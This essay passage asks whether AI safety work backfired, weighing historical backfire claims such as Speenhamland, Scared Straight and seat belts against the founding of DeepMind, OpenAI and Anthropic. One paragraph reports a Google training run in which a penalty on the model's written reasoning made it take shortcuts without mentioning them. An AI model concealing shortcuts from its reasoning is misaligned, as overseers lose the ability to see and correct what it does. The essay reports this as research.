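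That is correct, and it makes the quarrel over who was reactionary largely irrelevant. The more useful disagreement was about evidence. Chater and Loewenstein cited research in which people showed less support for a carbon tax when they were also offered a nudge. Sunstein answered that such a survey result does not show that any country lacks a carbon tax because of nudges. Showing that would require comparing countries that had nudges with otherwise identical countries that did not, but "history is run only once". He added that many of the people who worked for America's far-reaching climate legislation of 2022 also strongly favoured nudges. Sunstein made the stronger argument, but he showed only that the claim about whole countries lacks support, not that it is false.

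The debate over AI safety includes both kinds of accuser. Landau-Taylor, who opposes AI regulation, resembles the critics Hirschman described, while Ngo is closer to Chater and Loewenstein. Hirschman's scheme covers both, since he did not reserve it for conservatives.

An accuser who shares the goal is worth listening to, but does not necessarily deserve more credit than other critics. A person who has devoted a career to alignment research presumably does not want to learn that it made things worse, and may have seen things that outsiders did not. But people with the same goal often favour rival ways of reaching it. Chater and Loewenstein preferred taxes and regulation to nudges, and someone who wants governments to halt AI development may likewise be quick to believe that safety research inside companies has backfired. An insider can also enjoy being more clear-sighted than old colleagues,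 perhaps more than an outsider would. And an insider knows no more than anyone else about what would have happened if the field had never existed.

The accuser's aims matter more in deciding what should happen next. Chater and Loewenstein wanted researchers to put more of their effort into larger changes, but did not call for an end to nudges. An accuser who cares about AI safety will probably ask for different safety work, while an opponent of the field may want the work to stop. Even if the charge is true, each will still have to make a separate case for their remedy.

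### Acts that cannot be repeated

Of Hirschman's four reasons, only his point about learning directly explains why backfires should be rare. He limited it to policymaking that is "repetitive, incremental", and automatic enrolment is a good example. If a default contribution of 3 per cent reduces saving, the employer can raise it the following year. Sunstein says the best response to a convincing objection to a nudge is to nudge better.

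People can correct a mistake only if they see the result soon enough to act on it, are willing to change course, and can reverse the damage. Even governments do not always meet these conditions. In 1834 the British Parliament accepted the argument that poor relief created paupers, and made the workhouse the only form of assistance. Workhouses were meant to deter applicants, so they separated families and put inmates in special clothing. Demonstrations and riots followed, and officials never fully applied the law in the north of England. Hirschman thought the experience was so painful that it discredited the perversity thesis for a long time. Parliament made this mistake because it believed an earlier reform had backfired, and Britain learned from it slowly, while people in the workhouses suffered.

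There may be no chance to correct an act that happens only once. Burke's prediction about the French Revolution came true, and the revolutionaries could not try 1789 again with a different constitution. Hirschman's presumption is strongest for policies like a minimum wage, which a legislature can adjust every year, and weakest for large, sudden changes.

Several of the acts people blame AI safety for were of the second kind. Founders who have started a company and attracted staff and investors cannot undo its effect on competitors by changing their minds. If developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can copy them and nobody can take the copies back. Those who issue a successful warning also cannot make people forget it once they have heard it and decided that AI is a good investment.

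Other parts of the field do involve repeated decisions. Funders award grants every year, and researchers choose what to publish each time they finish a project. They could learn from earlier choices if they could see the results, but the harm in question is acceleration, and nobody can observe when AI would otherwise have arrived. If Ngo is right that these counterfactuals leave plenty of room for rationalisation, researchers could repeat a harmful choice for years without noticing.

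None of this shows that AI safety work backfired. Hirschman's reason for thinking that backfires are rare does not apply where people cannot learn from their mistakes, but this gives us no reason to think that backfires are common. In the example of the 1,000 reforms, we could no longer assume that 5 per cent backfire, but we would have no better grounds for assuming 50 per cent.

Recognising the pattern is therefore a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show whether the argument is right. Sunstein would prefer experiments, but no experiment can compare the world with a particular AI company to the same world without it. Critics can still say which act they mean and how it sped up AI development. They can look at whether other people were already working on the same thing, how soon those people would have finished, and whether the founders and investors would have acted without the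 warnings.

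## Backfire claims that have been tested

Few backfire claims get a proper test, but historians and social scientists have checked several of the best known. Some turned out to have little evidence behind them but kept circulating anyway. Researchers have measured a smaller number of real backfires.

### What historians found about Speenhamland

In May 1795, when war and poor harvests had made bread very expensive, the squires of Berkshire decreed at Speenhamland that a poor family should get help according to its size and the price of bread. If a labourer's wages fell short, the parish made up the difference from local taxes. Some other parishes drew up similar tables, called bread scales. Later writers used "Speenhamland" loosely for almost any relief given between 1795 and 1834 to people fit to work.

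By the end of that period the system had a terrible reputation. The economist Thomas Malthus had argued that fear of hunger makes the poor work and save, and that relief removes this fear and pays them to have children they cannot support. A Royal Commission adopted his reasoning in 1834 and blamed relief for low wages, bad work, idleness and illegitimate births. Parliament passed its workhouse law the same year.

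Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels accepted the commission's conclusion but blamed the farmers. Suppose a farmer pays eight shillings a week and the parish adds four so that the family can eat. The farmer can cut the wage to seven, because the parish will then add five. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi added that labourers could not resist such cuts because the law banned trade unions. The labour historian G. D. H. Cole had warned Polanyi in 1943 that he was treating the system as much more widespread than it was, but the manuscript had already gone to the publisher. So for more than a century, people on the right and the left claimed that help for the poor had made them poorer, though they explained it differently.

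The sociologists Block and Somers (2003), in *In the Shadow of Speenhamland*, reviewed forty years of historical research and concluded that the evidence did not support any of these stories. The commission's inquiry filled over 13,000 printed pages, but the commissioners analysed very little of this material. They relied mainly on hundreds of anecdotes from parish officials, most of them clergymen. Investigators in this period hardly ever questioned anyone who received relief.

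The economist Mark Blaug began the reassessment in the 1960s by showing that many parishes had never used the bread scale, even in wheat-growing districts. Another historian sampled sixteen parishes in Berkshire and found that none had used the Speenhamland scale at any point up to 1834. Where parishes did adopt a scale in the early years, they used it to get through a famine. Many other parishes bought grain and handed it out.

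Because practice varied so much, historians could compare places that used the bread scale with places that didn't, which the commission had not done. If the scale bred dependence, relief spending should have climbed faster where it was used and stayed high after bread became cheap again. D. A. Baugh collected figures for more than 700 parishes in Essex, Kent and Sussex. Spending rose and fell with the price of wheat, and the trend was much the same in parishes with and without a scale.

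Farm work did not collapse either. English wheat production more than doubled between 1811 and 1834, while the number of men working in agriculture grew by only about 8 per cent between 1811 and 1831. The records are poor, but even the historian most sceptical of an agricultural revolution in these decades thinks output per worker was flat or rose slightly, which is inconsistent with the ruin that the commission described.

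Wages are harder to interpret. An index of farm wages stood at 53 in 1790, 105 in 1812, 72 in 1824 and 79 in 1834. It shows a steep fall under Speenhamland if the comparison starts in 1812, but a rise of nearly half by 1834 if it starts in 1790. Prices also fluctuated sharply, so Block and Somers think it is a mistake to compare labourers' earnings in 1795 with those in 1834. Apart from the famine years, real wages rose, fell and then rose again.

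Spending on relief did increase sharply after 1813, along with rural distress, which is probably why the accusation seemed plausible. But wheat prices had collapsed at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, and farmers who could not pay their workers laid them off. Machines then replaced hand threshing, winter work that could make up a quarter of a year's labour on a wheat farm. Women lost their earnings from spinning and other crafts to northern factories, and enclosure deprived families of land where they had kept animals or grown vegetables. In one Kent parish in the 1830s, 60 per cent of labourers and small farmers needed relief during the winter. On this account the critics had reversed cause and effect, and relief grew because people were losing their incomes.

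Block and Somers are not neutral, since Block had already argued for a guaranteed income, the kind of policy that the Speenhamland story discredits. Part of their case is deduction, such as the argument that a farmer who cut wages would have lost his best workers to the next parish. They concede that some complaints may have been accurate, particularly those about men whom parishes sent round the farms to work for their relief and who knew they would get it however badly they worked. The economic historian George Boyer, in his 1989 article *Malthus Was Right After All*, found higher birth rates in parishes that paid allowances for children. This supports one link in Malthus's argument but does not establish the charge that relief increased poverty.

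### How the story reached 1996

Malthus published his argument in 1798, only three years after the Berkshire decree, and the clergyman Joseph Townsend had made much the same argument in 1786, so neither could have based it on the results of Speenhamland. Block and Somers think the claim lasted because it didn't depend on such evidence. Malthus presented it as a law of nature that, like gravity, operates whether or not we can see it. Someone who believes that relief must corrupt the poor can explain away a parish where it seems not to have.

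The story may also have been convenient. In 1819, largely on the advice of the economist David Ricardo, Parliament decided to restore the pound's pre-war value in gold. This kept prices falling and credit scarce, and worsened the farming slump. Blaming poor relief drew attention away from that decision. Boston Review's *The Power of Market Fundamentalism*, a review of a later book by the two sociologists, adds that the people who preached natural markets never gave up government control over them, but wanted to remove the protection the poor had enjoyed. This shows who gained from the story, though people can sincerely hold a belief that benefits them.

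The historians who later disproved this account had no equally simple one to replace it. They came from different schools, disagreed about many details, and mostly wrote for other historians.

American officials were still discussing Speenhamland under President Nixon. When his adviser Daniel Patrick Moynihan proposed a minimum income for poor families, another White House aide, Martin Anderson, circulated a memo made up of extracts from Polanyi. Anderson feared that a guaranteed income would end up capping wages. Nixon asked Moynihan to check Polanyi's history, and Moynihan's staff consulted historians. The Senate eventually defeated the plan. Anderson quoted Polanyi at length again in a 1978 book against welfare, though Polanyi had supported Vienna's socialist city government and had wanted to stop free-market economists from using Speenhamland in this way. A Canadian newspaper retold the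 Speenhamland story in 2000, when the prime minister floated a guaranteed income.

Charles Murray and others made the same argument against Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main American welfare programme, and in 1996 Congress ended poor families' entitlement to assistance. *From Poverty to Perversity* (Somers and Block, 2005) compares that law with the English law of 1834. The two countries had little in common, but in both cases critics of relief shifted the blame for poverty from economic conditions to relief itself. Somers and Block believe this argument helped the 1996 law pass. They make a strong case that the argument persisted, but their evidence that it changed votes is weaker, since the Republican Congress and a president who had promised to end welfare as Americans knew it had other reasons to support the law.

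### Law 200 and the psychological backfire effect

Critics accused Colombia's Law 200 of 1936, a land law, of ruining the tenants it was meant to help. Hirschman's defence of the law rests on weaker evidence than the case against the Speenhamland story. He studied the law for a 1963 book on three long-running policy problems in Latin America, but in his lecture he gives no count of the tenants who lost or gained land, so his defence is one scholar's judgement of the documents.

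After disproving one backfire claim, Hirschman at first attributed the critics' mistake to a Latin American failure complex, which he named *fracasomania*. By 1988 he thought that explanation too narrow, because he had found people in Europe and the United States reasoning in the same way. His revision is a useful warning against explaining a mistaken backfire claim by the character of the people who make it.

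In a more recent example from psychology, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010) studied how people respond to reading that something they believe is false. In *When Corrections Fail*, they gave 130 American students a mock news article in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. A randomly chosen group also read that investigators had found no stockpiles of banned weapons there. All the students then said how much they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before the invasion.

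Among conservatives, about a third of those who saw no correction agreed, compared with nearly two-thirds of those who did. The correction had apparently strengthened the belief it was meant to weaken, which became known as the backfire effect. But the sample was small, and conservatives were only a small part of it. In a second experiment, 197 students answered a differently worded question about the weapons, and the effect disappeared for conservatives as a whole. It did appear for the claim that tax cuts had raised government revenue.

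Journalists covered the finding widely, and some fact-checkers began to worry that they were doing harm. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported five experiments that looked for the effect in more than 10,100 people, about thirty times as many as in the two original experiments together. They tested corrections on 52 issues, including abortion, guns and immigration, where they thought a backfire was most likely. None of the corrections pushed people further into error. An earlier version of the paper reported one exception, on Iraqi weapons, but it disappeared when they worded the question more simply.

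The two pairs of researchers later worked together and showed supporters of Donald Trump a fact-check of one of his claims about crime. The supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him no less. A correction that improves people's knowledge without changing their loyalties has not backfired, though the result may discourage anyone who hoped that fact-checks would change votes. Nyhan has since written that the backfire effect does not explain why false political beliefs last so long.

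### Seat belts

The claim that seat belts backfired falls between the claims that failed and the backfires that researchers have confirmed, because the mechanism is plausible but its size is disputed. A driver who feels safer may drive faster. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that this had cancelled the entire benefit of the American safety rules of the 1960s, which required belts, padded dashboards, better brakes and other equipment. Engineering studies had implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the rules.

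Peltzman estimated how road deaths varied between 1947 and 1965 with factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the number of young drivers. He used the result to predict what deaths would have been from 1966 to 1972 without the new rules, and the actual number was about the same. His figures over time also suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but increased pedestrian deaths.

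Peltzman in effect put the offset ratio at about 1. People often cite his paper as proof that safety rules backfire, but his claim is nearer to the futility thesis. His result also depended heavily on his prediction of deaths without the rules. If those deaths would have grown faster after 1965 than the earlier pattern implied, the rules saved lives that his method missed. He was also studying a package of equipment at a time when most Americans didn't wear their seat belts, and as late as the early 1980s only about one in seven did.

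Later economists had better data because American states introduced seat belt laws in different years. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) followed every state from 1983 to 1997. Where the laws raised belt use, deaths fell. If belted drivers had become reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but Cohen and Einav found no significant increase in those deaths. Christopher Carpenter and Mark Stehr (2008) found that the laws cut teenagers' road deaths by about 8 per cent.

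However, Cohen and Einav's estimate of the lives saved was well below the government's. Careless driving could in principle explain some of the gap, but a simpler possibility is that cautious people are the first to buckle up, so the official method may have counted some lives saved by their caution as lives saved by belts. A smaller benefit than forecast is therefore not always evidence of an offset, since the forecast may have been too high. Hirschman correctly guessed in 1988, without giving figures, that belts would not increase the number of fatal accidents.

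### Prison visits that increased crime

In the 1970s, prisoners serving long sentences at Rahway in New Jersey began holding sessions for teenagers who had been in trouble or seemed likely to be. The prisoners shouted at the teenagers and described rape and murder in prison, hoping to frighten them into obeying the law. A television documentary, *Scared Straight!*, made the programme famous and reported that 16 of the 17 young people it followed had stayed out of trouble for three months. Many other states copied the idea.

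Most teenagers stay out of trouble in any three months, so the 94 per cent figure meant very little without a comparison group of similar teenagers who had not gone. The criminologist James Finckenauer compared 46 young people who attended the Rahway sessions with 35 who did not. Over the following six months, 41 per cent of those who attended committed a new offence, against 11 per cent of the others. Michigan's prison department had already run a similar test in 1967, randomly assigning 60 delinquent boys either to tour a reformatory or to stay away. Of the boys assigned to the tour, 43 per cent got into trouble again, compared with 17 per cent of the others. The department described the trial in a very short internal report, which it never published.

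Each of these studies was small, so chance could have produced a difference in any one of them. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues therefore searched for every randomised trial of such visits for their 2013 review, *'Scared Straight' and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*. They found nine, with almost 1,000 participants in total, and could combine the results of seven. The visits raised the odds of offending by a factor of about 1.7. If 20 out of 100 teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 30 would offend after one.

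Nobody has established why the visits did harm. They may have made crime look glamorous, or given the teenagers something to prove to their friends. The measurements are good enough that we can accept the harm without knowing its cause, whereas critics of Speenhamland had a detailed mechanism but almost no measurements. The practice continued despite this evidence. In 2011 an American television channel launched a new series, *Beyond Scared Straight*, which ran for several years.

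Google researchers found a related harm while training an AI model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty meant to discourage the model from taking shortcuts was accidentally also acting on its written reasoning, the notes it produces on the way to an answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over a small training run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before.

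### Five questions for any backfire claim

The same few questions separate the claims that survived testing from those that did not.

1. Did the stated aim itself get worse? The prison visits were supposed to reduce offending, and offending is what they increased. Boyer's higher birth rates are a side effect by comparison. The Google case is less clear than it looks. The penalty was meant to produce fewer shortcuts, and signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions did rise by 26 per cent. But the second run shows only that the penalty changed what the model wrote about them. The harm for which there is good evidence is to openness.

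2. What is the comparison? Critics looked at rural England before and after 1795, saw more poverty, and blamed relief. The makers of *Scared Straight!* looked at teenagers before and after a prison visit, saw little crime, and praised the visit. The same mistake made a useful policy look harmful and a harmful one look useful. Random assignment is the best remedy. When that is impossible, researchers can sometimes use differences between places, as they did with English parishes and American states.

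3. Does the harm exceed the benefit? If we can count the final outcome, such as deaths or arrests, and have a fair comparison, we do not need to measure the two separately, because the outcome already includes both. Cohen and Einav did not have to know how many drivers became careless in order to show that belt laws saved lives. When nobody can observe the final outcome, a critic has to estimate the harm and the benefit one at a time.

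4. Did anyone predict it in advance? With hindsight it is easy to invent a mechanism for almost any bad result, so a forecast from before the event deserves more weight than an explanation from after it. It deserves this only if the forecast could have failed. Malthus did predict that relief would ruin the rural poor, but the commissioners who announced that he was right already believed him, and they collected stories that agreed. A randomised trial makes prediction much less important. Few people expected frightening teenagers to turn them into criminals, and the trials are convincing all the same.

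5. What finding would make its holders give it up? Nyhan and Reifler's claim was precise enough for other people to run the experiment again, and when the results went against it they helped to run more. It is much harder to say what would have satisfied the commissioners of 1834. Falling relief rolls would have shown that strictness worked, and rising ones that the parishes had not been strict enough. The question is just as fair to put to the people whose project is under attack. Supporters of the prison visits could have named a reoffending rate at which they would stop, and the figures from Michigan were available nine years before the first session at Rahway.

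## Whether fear of AI created the companies that build it

Critics who say AI safety work backfired almost always cite DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They say that people who feared AI founded and financed all three companies, and so started the race they had warned about. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 and later sold it to Google. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI in December 2015. A group of former OpenAI staff started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021.

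If this was a perverse effect, four things must be true:

1. Concern about the dangers of AI moved the founders and early funders.
2. Without these people, the companies would not have existed, or would have started later.
3. The companies brought capable AI sooner.
4. The risk added by its earlier arrival was greater than the safety the companies gained.

Critics tend to focus on what the founders and funders believed, because they can quote letters, interviews and investment records. The other claims depend on what would have happened if these people had acted differently.

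### Torres, Hao and Ellen

The philosopher and historian Émile P. Torres made the most sweeping version of the charge in a 2024 Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Torres wrote that no group had done more to speed up the race to AGI than the "doomers", who founded companies, funded others, popularised the idea of AGI and organised conferences about it. Without them, Torres thought, "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now". In Torres's view, many of them expect somebody to build AGI eventually and think highly of their own intelligence, so they conclude that they should build it first.

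Torres compared them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be made captain, and concluded that governments should stop listening to them. If Torres's history is correct, it is a good reason to distrust these people's plans but a weaker reason to dismiss their warning, because people who helped create a danger may still be right that it exists.

The journalist Karen Hao puts less weight on fear in *Empire of AI* (2025). She objects to OpenAI treating AGI as inevitable, which let the company justify each larger model as preparation for something that was coming anyway. In a passage that Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*, Hao calls everything OpenAI did "the opposite of inevitable". She attributes the race to the company's billionaire backers, its unusual ideology, and Altman's drive, connections and fundraising talent, and says it could only have started at OpenAI.

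Remmelt Ellen, a critic from within the AI safety community, wrote an essay in 2025 about the people who founded Anthropic. Ellen calls the essay a countercase to what Anthropic's staff had written in their own defence, not a balanced analysis. It describes a sequence that Ellen thinks has happened three times. Founders talk about safety, which helps them recruit engineers and raise their first funding, and then come to depend on a large technology company for computing power and billions of dollars. People who no longer trust them leave or stand aside, and support the next company. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind under Google, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI under Altman.

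Ellen also admits that the essay simplifies by implying that people from the safety community built OpenAI's GPT language models by themselves. Ilya Sutskever officially directed the work, and other leading researchers had never committed to safety.

### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Legg was worried about AGI before he helped found DeepMind to build it. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, writes that Legg had already given talks warning about the risk. In 2011 Legg called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" on LessWrong, the discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky created. People often quote this remark, but Legg made it a year after DeepMind began, so the earlier talks are better evidence of what he thought when he started.

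DeepMind found its first large investor through Yudkowsky's circle. In 2006 Yudkowsky, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promise and dangers of AGI. Hassabis and Legg both spoke there in 2010. According to Salon, Hassabis then went to Thiel's house and asked him for money, and Thiel invested $1.85 million. The following year Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested. Yudkowsky's blog posts had persuaded Tallinn that AGI might threaten human survival.

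Torres infers that without the summit DeepMind might have started later or not at all. This is plausible, since few investors in 2010 took AGI seriously. The role of fear is less clear. A conference about promise and danger attracts people for both reasons, and Thiel may have invested simply because he hoped to make a profit. Legg seems to have been attracted to AGI as well as afraid of it. He later set up a technical safety team at DeepMind and also a secretive team to work on AGI itself. According to *What just happened?*, some colleagues called the AGI team the "danger team".

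A further problem with calling the result perverse is that the people who drew Legg into the subject at first wanted AGI to arrive, provided it was friendly. Yudkowsky's 2001 mailing list, to which Legg contributed, was announced as a place to discuss "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". The institute Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began with the stated purpose of creating a friendly, self-improving AI, and changed it only in 2007, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. Even if these people brought AGI sooner, they had not been trying to delay it. To call the result perverse, a critic would have to show that they made AGI less likely to be friendly.

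### OpenAI's founding emails

OpenAI left the best records, because Musk and the company fell out and some of Musk's and Altman's emails became public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI.

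A month later Altman suggested that the new laboratory aim to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all". In a November email that OpenAI has published, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. He also had a letter about regulation ready, but he wanted to get the laboratory going before he released it.

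These emails are good evidence that the founders thought about danger. But they were especially afraid of Google, which by then owned DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind win would be very bad news, because he believed the company wanted one mind to rule the world. Two months later he explained that he and the others had created OpenAI because they wanted people to approach AI with caution and didn't want any single company or person to control it.

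A person can fear a monopoly on AI without believing that AI will escape human control, and the two fears call for different remedies. A second laboratory weakens a monopoly, but it does nothing to prevent a loss of control and may bring one sooner. Google has not monopolised AI, so OpenAI arguably did what Musk wanted if the goal was to prevent a monopoly. Its founding could have backfired only as an attempt to keep AI under human control.

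On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, a correspondent whose name is blacked out in the released copy warned Musk that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. An advance prediction like this deserves more weight than hindsight, but the correspondent was objecting to the plan to give the technology away, not to the existence of another laboratory. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was meanwhile useful for recruitment. In 2019 the company did initially hold back the full version of its model GPT-2. Today's critics mostly blame OpenAI for starting a race, which is a different mechanism from the one in the warning.

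The charity Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It gave MIRI $3.75 million the same year, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. The OpenAI grant is clear evidence that a funder worried about AI helped pay for a company building it. But the grant came more than a year after OpenAI started, so it cannot explain the founding. Musk had promised to cover any part of a $1 billion commitment that other donors did not, and he eventually gave about $44 million. Open Philanthropy's grant mattered if OpenAI would have had to shrink without it, but a wealthy donor or an investor might have replaced the money.

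### Whether the founders meant it

Some defenders of AI safety reply that ambitious people only borrowed its language. If so, fear of AI did not motivate the founders, and the field should not be blamed for the companies they built.

The emails give this reply some support. In December 2015, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talented researchers. The drafts they exchanged that day include promises to benefit humanity and spread AI widely, but no mention of any danger.

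A sense of mission helped OpenAI recruit researchers who could earn more elsewhere. When DeepMind was preparing counteroffers to OpenAI's first recruits, Altman told Musk that the recruits felt great and were saying that DeepMind unfortunately did not have "do the right thing" on its side. In February 2016 OpenAI was offering new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a bonus worth $125,000. One candidate, who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock, was worried about taking such a large cut. Anyone who accepted a cut like that presumably did so partly for the mission.

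That weakens the defence, because an insincere founder can still depend on sincere staff and donors. As with Bostock's opportunists, it matters whether he could have managed without those people. But a mission to benefit humanity appeals to many people who have never worried about extinction, so to blame AI safety, a critic would have to show that fear of extinction in particular brought in people who would otherwise have stayed away.

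Ngo has seen firsthand how hard it is to judge Altman's motives. While working at OpenAI, he heard Altman argue that faster progress would make AI safer by using up spare computing power. He later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would create more spare computing power. In *What just happened?* Ngo says he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may instead have changed his mind, or wanted both things without noticing the conflict.

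What Musk and Altman wrote in 2015 is better evidence of why OpenAI was founded than their testimony in Musk's lawsuit, because by the time of the trial each had a strong interest in his own version. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company of abandoning their charitable mission. At the trial in Oakland in 2026, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all". He traced OpenAI's origins to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he said had called him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to seize control of the company, according to DW.

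On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, DW reported. The verdict form, published by The Decoder (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not decide the allegations themselves. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge had suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the time limit was a question of fact and, as Fortune (2026) quotes her, there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. The verdict is therefore not evidence of whether OpenAI's founders kept their promises or were sincere when they made them.

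### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

Critics often cite Altman's February 2023 post about Yudkowsky as an admission on behalf of the AI safety field. Altman wrote of accelerating AGI, but Torres, writing in Salon, paraphrases him as saying that Yudkowsky had probably contributed more than anyone to the AGI race. This small change makes the remark sound more damning, because a technology can arrive sooner without a race.

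In the rest of the post, which Torres quotes with light editing, Altman gave three reasons: Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly any respectable person would discuss the subject, and had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". The history of the Singularity Summit supports the claim about DeepMind. The claim about OpenAI has little support besides Altman's word. The collected emails from 2015 don't mention Yudkowsky, but they are only a selection, and his writing could have influenced Altman years earlier.

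Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Torres took the remark as partly a joke, but Altman may also have meant it. Later that month, in the essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to come soon and develop gradually. On that view, anyone who brought AGI sooner had done the world a service, so Altman was not admitting that AI safety had backfired.

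### Who started and paid for Anthropic

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. Dario Amodei had helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and had told an interviewer that he saw no reason in principle why AGI could not destroy humanity. The founders later said they left over a disagreement about safety. Hao agrees, but says the disagreement was also about power, because Amodei wanted to develop AI according to his own values. One of those who left told her that the cost of training a leading model was rising so fast that anyone who wanted to compete was "on a clock". The founders may have left because they feared AI, but the risk of being shut out of the market affected their timing.

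People worried about AI also provided much of Anthropic's first funding. Tallinn led a $124 million investment round and put in $25 million himself, according to Salon. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gives heavily to effective altruist causes, was another early backer. The team behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX led the next, much larger round in 2022. FTX's founders were also financing AI safety through a separate fund until the exchange collapsed that November. Amazon has since invested $8 billion.

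Anthropic would probably not exist without people who feared AI, who included its founders, many of its early staff and its first investors. But when it was founded, OpenAI had released GPT-3, and Google and DeepMind had large research groups, so Anthropic's founding may have made less difference to the pace of AI. DeepMind had few rivals in 2010, so its founding could have made more difference, but it is less certain that fear was the reason it existed. Torres treats the three companies as proof of the same claim, but each is strong evidence for a different part of it.

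### Whether others would have built it anyway

The founders' and funders' concern about AI is well documented, and there is some evidence that the companies needed their money. Whether AI would have come later without them is a matter of judgement that no document can settle. The main argument against the critics is that rival laboratories and cheaper computers would have produced large models at about the same time.

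OpenAI had rivals. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. OpenAI's early emails about pay mention many offers from Google, Facebook, Apple and DeepMind to the people it was trying to hire. If OpenAI had never existed, most of those people would probably have continued doing AI research elsewhere.

Hao replies that other companies had the researchers but were not willing to spend the money. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google, urged his division to combine its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them two years later. Researchers at Facebook asked for similar resources and did not get them. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China, however impressive, could have raised $1 billion for a technology without being able to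 say exactly what it would be good for.

This is the best evidence that OpenAI made a difference. It shows that executives at rich companies hesitated for two years even after seeing a large language model succeed, and they would presumably have hesitated longer without that example. It is not quite evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI, because Dean and the others were already reacting to GPT-3.

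Ngo nevertheless thinks Hao is wrong that the technology could only have come from OpenAI. In a footnote to *What just happened?*, he objects that she does not take Moore's law seriously enough. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, which makes computing steadily cheaper. A model that only OpenAI would pay for in 2020 would eventually have been cheap enough for a more cautious company or a university to build.

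Ngo and Hao are partly talking about different things. Ngo takes Hao to mean that nobody else would have built large language models, but the passage he quotes is about the enormous cost of OpenAI's models and the race to make them larger. Someone would surely have built large language models eventually, but that does not mean several companies would have competed to spend tens of billions of dollars on them.

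A simple calculation shows how much Moore's law can settle. Suppose that the price of computing halves every two years, and that a rival would have trained the same model as soon as it became affordable. The delay would then be:

delay in years = 2 × log₂(what OpenAI spent ÷ the most a rival would have spent)

A rival willing to spend half as much would have been two years behind, one willing to spend a quarter as much would have been four years behind, and one willing to spend a tenth as much would have been nearly seven years behind. Better training methods would shorten these delays. But chip makers improved their products partly because AI companies were buying so many, so chip prices might have fallen more slowly without the boom.

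Ngo is therefore right that falling costs would eventually have led to a product like ChatGPT without OpenAI, but it could have arrived several years later. Ellen's guess that OpenAI brought it forward by at least a few years is consistent with this. A much better estimate may be impossible, because the answer depends on how much hesitant executives would have spent if OpenAI had not existed.

Even if Hao is right about OpenAI, AI safety is only partly responsible. The causes she lists include the company's ideology, which has an obvious connection with fear of AI, but also Altman's gift for raising money, which does not. The founders also did not set out to build the ever larger language models that later started the race. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that a lack of key ideas was holding AI back, and that huge clusters of computers were useful but less important. People might have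 founded OpenAI for the same reasons without ever deciding to build those models.

### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Anthropic's leaders accept that AI is dangerous and argue that this is a reason for careful people to build it. Their two main arguments are that researchers need the most capable models to study how such models go wrong, and that a company that takes precautions and still competes successfully pressures its rivals to take them too. Amodei calls this second effect a "race to the top". He told Time magazine that he was not claiming Anthropic were the good guys, and that he wanted to make it possible for everyone to be good guys.

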